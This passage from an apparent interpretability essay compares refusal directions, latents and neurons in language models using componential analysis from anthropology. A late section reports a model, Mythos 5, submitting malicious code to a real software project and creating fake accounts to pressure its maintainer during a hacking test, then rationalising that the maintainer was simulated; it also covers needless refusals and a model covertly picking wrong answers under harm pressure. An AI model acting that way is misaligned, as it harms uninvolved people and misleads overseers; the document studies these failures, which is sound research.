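Models also decline harmless requests, such as transcribing a recording they cannot hear. Joad and colleagues compared eleven sets of prompts, which they divided into four groups.

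| Group | Sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Safety and policy | Two general safety sets, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, professional advice |
| Capability limits | Tasks the model cannot do, questions that treat it as a person |
| Missing information | Incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer |
| Needless refusal | Safe requests that sound dangerous |

They used three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each set, they subtracted the average activation for 32 harmless prompts that the model answered from the average for 32 prompts that it refused. They usually took these activations at or just before the last token of the prompt.

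The last group's name is misleading. Its prompts come from XSTest, which pairs safe requests with unsafe ones that look similar. According to the paper's appendix, the refused prompts behind this direction were the unsafe ones. The direction therefore belongs with the safety sets, and it was closest to the direction for help with crimes, with a cosine of 0.72.

#### How similar the directions are

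Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. In Gemma, the only model for which they give the full matrix, the 55 cosines average 0.55 and range from −0.06 to 0.92. The next table averages them by group, leaving out the XSTest direction.

| Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Among the six safety and policy sets | 0.77 |
| Among the four sets on capability limits and missing information | 0.64 |
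| Between these two clusters | 0.47 |

Sampling error does not explain the differences. When the researchers drew new prompts from the same set and recomputed its direction, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged at least 0.96.

The cosine of 0.47 doesn't show that all refusals have something in common, because these ten directions all start from the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes them look alike. Suppose that three unrelated groups of prompts lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The lines from one corner to the other two meet at 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore have a cosine of 0.5.

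Reblitz-Richardson showed this effect in a small language model with six unrelated distinctions, including tense, topic and sentiment. The directions for these distinctions had an average cosine of 0.53 when all six were compared against the same neutral sentences, and 0.013 when each had its own matched sentences. So the cosine of 0.47 between the clusters isn't evidence that they share an element. The cosine of 0.77 among safety refusals is well above what a shared comparison pool alone would probably produce.

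The similarities support two groups instead of four. Capability limits and missing information do not separate. The closest pair in their cluster, with a cosine of 0.80, is tasks the model cannot do, from the first category, and questions with no determinate answer, from the second. The distinction between "I can't" and "nobody could know" is small at this point in Gemma, although English speakers can make it easily.

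One of the general safety sets comes from the same collection as the four sets on capability and missing information, and similar wording probably accounts for some of its resemblance to them. Its average cosine with those four is 0.64, compared with 0.43 for the other safety sets. It is still closer to the sets on hate speech and crime, with cosines of 0.88 and 0.89.

These results fit Zhao and colleagues' report that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. In Joad and colleagues' matrix, too, the directions for refusing hate speech and refusing to help with a crime are nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.92. Refusal directions in the matrix differ more when the reason for refusing is something other than safety.

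#### One effect on whether the model refuses

Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. The test used 200 prompts, 50 from each of the four cells, so the unsteered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Strong steering made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Ten of the eleven directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen, but the direction for incomplete requests raised refusals to about two-thirds in Llama and barely changed them in Qwen.

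Joad and colleagues compare steering to a single control knob, but at these strengths Gemma refuses almost everything, which hides differences between directions that appear with weaker steering. At 60% of the full strength, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47% of harmless prompts, while the directions for hate speech, crimes and professional advice made it refuse all of them. All the directions push towards refusal, but some need much stronger steering to produce it.

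The researchers also suppressed the part of Gemma's activations associated with safety refusals, which again separated the two clusters. At most 15% of refusals remained in any safety set, compared with 34% to 45% for capability limits and missing information. Some of what produces these other refusals is therefore separate from what produces safety refusals.

#### Different reasons for refusing

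The directions also affected the reasons the models gave. When a model was asked how to steal money from an old woman, steering it along the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it did not understand. Steering along the direction for unsupported tasks made it reply that it had no body, and steering along the direction for crimes made it reply that stealing is wrong.

To measure how the style of refusal varies with the direction, Joad and colleagues had another model classify 25 steered responses per direction. In Gemma, both capability directions produced refusals about the model's limits every time, and most refusals from the safety directions were about harm. The pattern was weaker in Llama. Along its direction for treating the model as a person, 48% of responses cited safety, more than any other reason. The claim that the direction determines the style of refusal is therefore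 well supported for Gemma but only partly supported for the other models.

The difference in style could come from topic, since crimes and audio recordings are different subjects. The researchers found that every set covered many subjects, and they also rewrote prompts to change the reason for refusing while keeping the topic. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and steered with the new direction, refusals citing the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The three reverse rewrites raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and any one of these increases could be chance. Two other rewrites had no such effect. Topic is therefore not the whole explanation, but only one of the six rewrites gives clear evidence of this.

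### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

A separate analysis by Joad and colleagues allows the additive test from the kinship terms. If harm and refusal add, the step from answering to refusing should be the same for harmful requests as for harmless ones:

refused harmful − answered harmful = refused harmless − answered harmless

In Gemma, the cosine between these two steps was about 0.28, or 0.24 when the researchers used XSTest to estimate the first step. If the steps were identical, noise in the estimates should lower the cosine only to about √(0.86 × 0.77) ≈ 0.81, because separate estimates of the first step had a cosine of 0.86 with each other and separate estimates of the second had a cosine of 0.77.

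A needless refusal is thus not simply a justified refusal with the harm removed, at least in this model. The comparison has a flaw, however, because many of the harmless requests that a model refuses contain words such as "kill", which are not typical of harmless requests. The second step therefore includes the difference between alarming and ordinary wording as well as between refusing and answering.

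This analysis is also hard to reconcile with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who found that needlessly refused requests were close to refused harmful ones at the end of the prompt. In Gemma, the step from answered harmless requests to needlessly refused ones had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the step from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones. At that cosine, the first step would have to be more than five times as long as the second for the average needlessly refused request to be closer to the refused harmful requests than to the answered ones. A comparison that used XSTest gave a higher cosine of 0.39, and the two studies used different models and prompts. It is therefore still unclear whether needless refusals share a representation with justified ones.

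### A shared core with additions

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why different directions have similar effects. For each of the eleven sets, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 latents at one layer by how much more often each fired on refused prompts than on answered ones. The same 893 latents were in the top 1,000 for all eleven sets. They interpret these as a reusable core of refusal, to which each kind of refusal adds its own latents.

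The core probably contains fewer than 893 latents. Most latents are inactive on any given token, so fewer than 1,000 may score above zero in a set. Latents tied at zero would then fill the rest of the list, and the same ones could appear in all eleven lists. The shared pool of harmless prompts also makes the rankings more alike.

Steering with only the ten highest-ranked latents from each set provides better evidence. Strong steering of this kind made Gemma refuse 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of harmless ones. Random sets of latents had much weaker effects. The ten highest-ranked latents from any one set are therefore enough to cause many kinds of refusal, though the ten may differ between sets.

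The division into a core and additions resembles a componential analysis. The shared core would be what makes a response a refusal at all, as "human" is common to "man" and "woman", and the additions would be the features that distinguish its kinds. A table for the four groups might look like this:

| Kind of refusal | Declines | Cites harm | Cites the model's limits | Asks for information | Request is harmful |
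|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | + | + | − | − | + |
| Capability limit | + | − | + | − | − |
| Missing information | + | − | − | + | − |
| Needless | + | + | − | − | − |

Anyone who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour needs the "declines" column, because steering mainly changes whether the model declines, though an analyst of word meanings would drop it. Needless refusals are hard to recognize from the response alone because they differ from safety refusals only in the table's last column, which describes the request.

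The latents fit such a table only roughly. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each of the highest-ranked latents using the 20 prompts that activated it most strongly. Some labels were specific to one set of prompts. For example, GPT-4 labeled a latent from the hate-speech prompts as harassment, and its label for one from the questions that treat the model as a person was stock tips with a deadline. Other labels changed with the prompts, as when GPT-4 labeled one latent "Commissioned public-harm communications" after seeing examples from all the sets, but "Unsupported modality request" after seeing only prompts about capabilities.

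The researchers conclude that this latent has more than one meaning. It might instead respond to something that both kinds of prompt share, such as an instruction to produce a particular piece of work. As in the analysis of kin terms, the feature a labeller finds depends on which cases they compare.

Even a shared core need not be a single direction, because other researchers have described a cone of many directions that each produce refusal.

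### Kinds of harm

The refusal sets distinguish hate speech from crime, but both count as harmful. Moral psychologists disagree about whether harm underlies all moral judgement. On one view, people condemn disloyalty or disrespect because they perceive someone being hurt. Moral foundations theory instead treats care versus harm as one of several moral concerns.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi et al., 2026) tested five of the concerns in moral foundations theory (all but liberty) in 14 models. The researchers used about 200 short scenarios for each concern and a similar number about breaches of social convention. They computed mean-difference directions from these scenarios, then measured how well each direction separated moral texts from texts about convention.

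All five directions separated moral texts from conventional ones in all seven base models, which have had no post-training, but only modestly. The separation was 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a moral text would outscore a conventional one about 55% to 69% of the time. Choosing the best layer for each comparison also makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

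These distinctions existed before post-training, which changed their size. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separation for care increased by 0.35, while in Qwen2.5 7B all five separations shrank. Post-training can thus make harm more or less distinct from other wrongs in a model's activations.

Steering along the directions shifted the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values, and the effect was nearly linear in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. Sparse autoencoders also revealed finer distinctions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the latents most closely aligned with care formed separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress.

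Yu and colleagues interpret their results as support for several moral dimensions rather than a single dimension of harm. But separability alone can't show which view is right, because physical suffering and emotional distress are also separable, and both are plainly kinds of harm. The choice of contrast is also a problem, because when the comparison texts for one concern came from the other four, the subtraction removed whatever all five share, including any common element of harm.

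Reblitz-Richardson instead compared each concern with matched neutral sentences, which leaves in place any element the concerns share. The six directions had an average cosine of 0.26, far above the 0.013 for unrelated concepts, so they do share one. The cosine was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps and then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, so the model first learned a general distinction between moral and neutral text and then refined the individual concerns.

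The common element could be perceived harm, as the single-dimension view predicts. It could also be emotional intensity, because moral sentences tend to be more upsetting than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the comparison that would separate the two. One way to do so would be to have people rate how much harm and how much emotion each sentence conveys, then test which ratings better predict the sentence's position along the shared direction.

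The six concerns may not be the model's own categories. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations for moral sentences without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the six concerns. Agreement was at most 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A probe can find the six concerns because someone has supplied them, much as the Yale students could code any society under Murdock's ready-made headings.

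#### Conflicts between two concerns

If moral concerns worked like semantic features, the activation for a dilemma would be close to a sum of the two concerns in conflict. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of concerns. One dilemma sets care against authority by having a nurse give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain.

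For each pair, a probe found the direction that separated the dilemmas from neutral sentences. The two single-concern directions define a plane, and the measure is the share of the dilemma direction's squared length that lies in that plane:

*S* = |projection of *d* onto the plane|²

where *d* has length 1. A random direction in the model's 2,048 dimensions would have an *S* of about 0.001. The dilemmas averaged 0.118 at their best layers, compared with 0.044 for planes made from two concerns that the dilemma did not involve. Both concerns usually contributed about equally.

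An *S* of 0.118 corresponds to a cosine of √0.118 ≈ 0.34 between the dilemma direction and the plane. The single-concern directions are therefore recognizable in the dilemma direction, but they account for only about 12% of it. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the conflict itself. Some of it must come from differences in format, since the dilemmas are short stories and the single-concern examples are plain statements. Some must also be noise, because each probe was trained on only 16 pairs of sentences. That noise would keep *S* below 1 even if the dilemma direction were an exact sum of the single-concern directions.

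A table that describes harm with one column for each concern would miss much of what distinguishes one dilemma from another. A request in which a patient's comfort conflicts with the law may need a column for that conflict.

### From particular dangers to refusal

Two Anthropic studies trace how a model goes from recognizing harm to refusing. The first, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, March 2025), examined what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user asked for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Latents for the danger of that mixture activated more general latents for harmful requests, which promoted refusal. The researchers suggested that the model learns about particular dangers in pretraining and groups them into a general category in post-training.

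This arrangement is a tree, with "harmful request" above the particular dangers. It would also explain why Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more by category than refusal directions do, since the model would group the particular dangers under "harmful request" before refusing.

In an Anthropic update from November 2025, Goel and colleagues examined a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds help without openly refusing. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They call this effect harm pressure and describe their findings as preliminary.

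The model still distinguished the right answer. In 93% of cases, a latent for correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The failure came in the attention heads that select an option, and the researchers traced it in three steps:

1. Normally, a latent for needing an answer interacts with the latent for correct answers, and this draws the heads' attention to the correct option.
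2. After a harmful statement, latents for harm fire on dangerous phrases, and another latent, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", also becomes active. Together these reduce the heads' attention to the correct option.
3. The two effects compete, so both options receive similar attention and the wrong one often comes out slightly ahead.

Weakening the refuse-and-redirect latent restored accuracy to 93%. Weakening the harm latent on the correct option did not work consistently, but strengthening it on the *wrong* option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm over many layers and latents, while this form of refusal depends largely on one latent. Alternatively, their method may have missed some of the latents for harm.

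The same refuse-and-redirect latent is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. The researchers found signs of a similar mechanism when users listed medical symptoms and the model sent them to a doctor, and when users asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a real one. This is consistent with a common core shared by refusals made for different reasons.

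The four-cell table also has no place for one kind of response to harm pressure. A model that picks the wrong option has neither refused nor given the help the user asked for. Its answer resembles a lie by the criterion of belief, because the latent for correct answers still marks the other option. Intent is harder to establish, because a model trying to mislead the user should choose the wrong option nearly every time. This one was right about half the time, which looks more like interference between two mechanisms than a plan to deceive. The refusal column therefore needs at least a third value, for responses that look like compliance but withhold the help.

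## Where the method fails for categories without words

When Claude 3.5 Haiku picked wrong answers after an alarming statement, it neither refused nor helped, and English has no everyday word for what it did. Componential analysis starts from a list of words, so it misses categories like this one, and no later step can recover them.

### Categories without a name

Berlin and colleagues found unnamed groups of Tzeltal plants by having informants sort plant names into piles. A researcher studying a language model can start from whole requests instead, which need no names.

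Some unnamed categories are hard to guess because they depend on a relationship between two features. Boster gives an example of categories that have names in Awajún, the language of the Aguaruna, but not in English.

| | Brother | Sister |
|---|---|---|
| **A man's** | *yatsu* | *uma* |
| **A woman's** | *uma* | *kai* |

*Uma* means a sibling of the opposite sex. The speaker's sex alone doesn't predict the word, and neither does the sibling's.

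A model could have a category without a word for it. Suppose it helps nurses with questions about drug doses and locksmiths with questions about locks, but refuses when a nurse asks about locks or a locksmith asks about doses. In each refused request, the question doesn't match the person's job. An analyst who looked at jobs and topics separately would find that the model refused half the requests from each job and half the requests on each topic, and might conclude that its refusals were random.

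The analyst also cannot try every grouping. Boster describes a 1967 study by Sara Nerlove and A. Kimball Romney of eight kinds of sibling, which differ in the speaker's sex, the sibling's sex and which of the two is older. A language could group them in 4,140 ways, but only 12 ways occurred regularly in 245 societies. Nerlove and Romney explained this partly by limits on human thinking, such as the rarity of "either this or that" categories. Language models may not have the same limits, and even 20 requests can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways.

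A researcher could instead sort the requests first and name the groups last:

1. Collect several thousand varied requests without marking any of them as harmful, and divide them at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, group requests that have similar activations. Separately, group those that the model treats alike, for instance by adding the same kind of warning.
3. Check whether the groups also appear in the second half and when the requests are reworded.
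4. Read the requests in each group, look for features that separate it from the others, and only then choose a name.

Requests need to be grouped both by their activations and by how the model treats them. A nurse's question about locks and a locksmith's question about doses share neither a job nor a topic, so their activations may be far apart, and only the model's treatment of them would show that they belong together. Agreement between the two groupings is also useful evidence because nobody has an independent classification of requests, whereas Berlin and colleagues could compare their informants' piles with botanical classification. If the model adds a warning to 80% of the requests in a group found from activations and to 10% of the others, the group probably matters to its behaviour, even if nobody can say what the requests have in common.

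Sorting can't reveal a category if the collection lacks the right cases. Suppose a model refuses questions that don't fit the asker's job. If the collection includes nurses asking about locks but no locksmiths asking about doses, the analyst will see only that the model refuses to tell nurses about locks.

### Categories that don't fit one direction

Researchers looking for semantic features in activations usually assume that each feature has one direction. This assumption can fail, as in the example of the nurses and locksmiths. Suppose the first number in an activation is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a locksmith, and the second is +1 for doses and −1 for locks.

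| Request | Activation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, doses | (1, 1) | Helps |
| Locksmith, locks | (−1, −1) | Helps |
| Nurse, locks | (1, −1) | Refuses |
| Locksmith, doses | (−1, 1) | Refuses |

The average activation is (0, 0) both for the requests the model answers and for those it refuses, so the mean difference is zero. No linear probe can separate the two groups either. The two numbers still determine the response, since their product is +1 when the model helps and −1 when it refuses. Adding a column for the product, as in the regression for lying, fixes the table once the analyst knows which two features to combine.

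#### Cones

Refusal presents the opposite problem, because many directions can produce it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They started with a random direction and adjusted it according to its effect on the model's answers, instead of subtracting one average from another. One requirement was that adding more of the direction make refusal steadily more likely.

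They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has this effect, and found cones with several dimensions. A cone consists of all the directions

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

where the *b*s have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, no *λ* is negative and at least one is above zero. In two dimensions, if *b*₁ is (1, 0) and *b*₂ is (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, −1), since a negative weight could work against refusal.

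This makes cosines harder to interpret. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both make the model refuse, yet their cosine is 0, which would normally suggest two unrelated properties. Two directions picked at random from a three-dimensional cone of this kind have an average cosine of 0.75. So we can't infer how many categories of refusal a model has from the moderate cosines that Joad and colleagues found between kinds of refusal.

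Directions at right angles may also affect each other. Suppose an activation has components *a* and *b* along two such directions, and the next layer replaces *b* with *b* + 0.5*a*. Moving the activation 2 units along the first direction then raises *b* by 1. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, *representational independence*, in which changing the activation along either direction must leave the other unaffected in later layers too. They found several refusal directions that pass this test and concluded that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

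A single "refuses" column would hide these mechanisms. A researcher could try to separate them by looking for requests that activate one direction but not another, then asking what those requests have in common. Some directions in the cone may have no such requests, because the researchers chose them for their effect on the model, and ordinary text may never activate them.

#### Curves

A property that varies by degrees might follow a curve. Suppose the severity of a harm moves an activation around half a circle, from (1, 0) for trivial harm through (0, 1) for moderate harm to (−1, 0) for extreme harm. The difference between extreme and trivial harm is (−2, 0), which is zero in the second coordinate. Steering halfway from trivial to extreme harm gives (0, 0), which isn't moderate harm or any other point on the curve.

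A researcher who compares only the trivial and extreme levels can't tell whether severity follows a straight line. When the moderate level is included, the step from trivial to moderate is (−1, 1), and the step from moderate to extreme is (−1, −1). The cosine between these steps is 0, but it would be 1 if severity followed a straight line.

A line may not even separate categories that lie on a closed curve, such as the circle of hues. If red, yellow, green and blue are evenly spaced around the circle, yellow and blue project onto the same point on the line from red to green.

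*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an October 2025 study listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found geometric structure behind a model's performance on a counting task. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape with more dimensions. A curve is easier to find for counting than for harm because counting has an obvious order.

Anthropologists had a similar difficulty with colour, which varies continuously. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay made progress by asking people for the best example of each colour, because people agreed much more about those than about the boundaries. For a curved property of a model, a researcher could likewise record the activations for clear examples at several points along the curve and classify a new case by the nearest example. This method gives up plus and minus values, but it doesn't require the examples to lie on a straight line.

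### Rival sets of latents

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to covert categories because they can produce candidate distinctions that have no name, but those distinctions depend partly on how many latents the researcher allows.

The eight kin terms from "father" to "niece" show why. Suppose each feature value (male, female, senior, junior, direct and indirect) has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to the others. "Father" is then the sum of the vectors for male, senior and direct. An autoencoder could rebuild all eight words in two ways. The penalty in the table is the part of the training loss that discourages latents from firing.

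| What each latent represents | Latents needed | Latents that fire on a word | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature value | 6 | 3, each at strength 1 | 3*λ* |
| A whole word | 8 | 1, at strength √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1.73*λ* |

The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly either by representing the feature values, which it can do with six latents, or by giving each word its own latent. With eight latents, the second method gives a lower loss, so the autoencoder uses it and the latents no longer show the semantic features. Boster described the same trade-off for vocabularies.

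*Splitting* occurs when several narrow latents in a larger autoencoder replace a broad latent from a smaller one. One latent for deception might split into latents for fraud, excuses and flattery. An analyst would then find one category or three, depending on the autoencoder's size.

In *absorption*, a specific latent also represents a general feature, and the general latent does not fire on those cases. Suppose that deception and fraud each have a vector of length 1, at right angles, and that the activation for a passage about fraud is the sum of the two. If two latents fire, the penalty is 2*λ*. A single latent pointing along the sum reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2*λ* ≈ 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours a "fraud" latent that already includes deception, and the "deception" latent does not fire on fraud. An analyst who used the latents to fill in a table would wrongly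 give fraud a minus for deception. This is a particular risk in trees, where every instance of the specific category is also an instance of the general one.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites splitting, absorption and autoencoders' errors in reconstructing activations as drawbacks of such methods.

Two autoencoders with different latents can rebuild the same activations equally well, so accurate rebuilding doesn't show which distinctions the model uses. Burling made a similar objection to feature tables. A researcher can train autoencoders of several sizes and keep the distinctions that recur, but the same penalty may produce the same absorption every time. It therefore also helps to train an ordinary probe for deception and check the cases where the probe and the latent disagree. Steering can then test whether the distinction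 affects the model's answers.

### Labels that come from the prompts

A researcher names a mean difference after the distinction they had in mind, but the two groups of prompts may also differ in other ways.

Suppose that 90% of the harmful prompts are commands, compared with 50% of the harmless ones, and the rest are statements. If *h* is the vector for harm and *c* is the vector for being a command, the mean difference is

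*d* = *h* + (0.9 − 0.5)*c* = *h* + 0.4*c*

If *h* and *c* are at right angles, with lengths of 1 and 5, *d* has a cosine of 0.89 with the command vector and only 0.45 with the harm vector. It mostly distinguishes commands from statements, though the researcher would call it a harm direction. The table shows where four sentences would lie along *d*.

| | Statement | Command |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | "My uncle framed a picture": 0.00 | "Explain how to frame a picture": 4.47 |
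| **Harmful** | "My uncle framed a colleague": 0.45 | "Explain how to frame a colleague": 4.92 |

The question about a picture gets almost ten times the "harm" score of the sentence about the framed colleague. Yet the direction would look convincing in a test that used only commands, because the harmful command still scores higher than the harmless one.

If both groups contain the same share of commands, the second term disappears and *d* equals *h*. But balancing works only for differences the researcher has thought of, and harmful prompts may also be angrier or contain rarer words. A better check is to score harmful sentences that are polite and harmless ones that are angry, such as a courteous request for help with fraud and a furious request for a soup recipe. If the request for the recipe scores higher, "harm" is the wrong name for the direction.

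Componential analysis is harder for unnamed categories because a researcher who has found a group of requests by sorting has no definition from which to write matched prompts. Any label is a guess about what the requests have in common, so it should predict which other requests belong in the group. If the label is "mismatch between job and question", the group should include an electrician's question about tax law but not one about wiring.

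### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

A model can correctly apply a clearly named category when questioned without being guided by it when it acts. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people unconnected to the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

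The institute's researchers then tested what the model would say and do in the same situation. During a long task, the model's work is periodically condensed into a summary from which it continues. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, made up to 16 edits to a summary from just before the attack. The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was using the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue, with simulated replies to its commands, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

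After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The experiment resembles Goodenough's check on "uncle", in which he changed one condition at a time to see whether the word changed. Here, the conditions that affected the word differed from those that affected the action. Evidence that the maintainer was real changed what Mythos 5 called harmful but not whether it attacked, while an explicit prohibition cut attacks to 12%. A feature table built from the model's answers would have made the wrong prediction in every run with 16 edits and no prohibition.

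Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models.

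#### Why the answers and the actions differ

One explanation is that the question makes a model apply a category that it doesn't apply while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may never have considered such harm until somebody asked.

Järviniemi and colleagues think motivated reasoning better explains Mythos 5's behaviour. The model often said, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it said the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. All 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were random, some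 would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. On this account, the distinction between real and simulated people does affect the model's behaviour, but the model puts people in whichever category lets it finish the task.

The model's activations might help to distinguish between the explanations. A researcher could validate a harm probe on the model's answers to questions, then apply it in the middle of the task. A low score would suggest that the model hadn't applied the category, while a high score would suggest that it had but that something had overridden it. The probe would first have to work in both settings, and many probes for lying did not.

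A larger experiment shows that the same action can also have different reasons behind it. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
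| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult. A table of actions therefore needs a column for whether the attack seemed feasible. Without it, the table would group the two models together, and readers would expect both to hold back when an attack was easy.

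These reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove their actions. The newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so their lower rates may not carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the replies to its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. All the scenarios involved hacking, and other kinds of work might give different results.

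To fix this, researchers can build a table for actions, separate from the table for words, by changing one condition at a time in realistic tasks and recording what the model does. Written reasoning may become less useful for this. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models to work that can be used sooner in safety, such as monitoring activations.

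### Whether single neurons are readable

Several researchers argued in 2026 that models are easier to decompose than these failures suggest. Their argument is about *neurons*, which are units inside each layer of the model itself, unlike latents, which belong to a second network that a researcher trains. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result to the activation. For years, most researchers considered neurons uninterpretable because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs.

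Arora and colleagues tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked the neurons by their influence on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference almost completely, which is roughly as few units as with autoencoder latents. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because they used the combined output of a layer's neurons instead of each neuron's own activation, which by itself made the set of units about 100 times larger.

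In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

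In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, the inputs that activate one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B mix computer security with the Bible, but the neuron adds "John" in both contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel.

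Whether such a neuron has one meaning depends on what counts as one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* notes that researchers use several criteria, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another, as the "John" neuron arguably does. Likewise, Cammarata's jobs, Shone and Dunlap's concepts, and Arora and colleagues' small sets of neurons are different measures, so they don't all confirm the same claim.

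Even when individual neurons are readable, a category may be spread across many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, so by this measure an analyst has more to read in larger models.

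#### What readable neurons would repair

Readable neurons would help most with the problem of rival sets of latents. Two researchers who study the same model have the same neurons, and no penalty or choice of size can split or absorb them. The researchers may still group or describe the neurons differently.

A researcher could also look for neurons that fire on a group of requests without having a word for the group. The neurons' labels could still mislead. For example, the automated description of when the "John" neuron fires doesn't mention "John", so a researcher who relied on it would miss what the neuron contributes. Checking inputs and outputs together makes such mistakes easier to catch.

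A readable neuron may still not fit a feature table. Cammarata describes one that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but no single condition covers all the cases. The result is an "either this or that" category, a kind Nerlove and Romney found to be rare in kinship. An analyst could describe it with a main case and a list of extensions, as a dictionary does, but not with one row of pluses and minuses.

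Cones and curves would also remain. If 200 neurons together produce refusal, we could know what each one does and still not know how they combine. The example of the nurses and locksmiths shows this problem with just two numbers.

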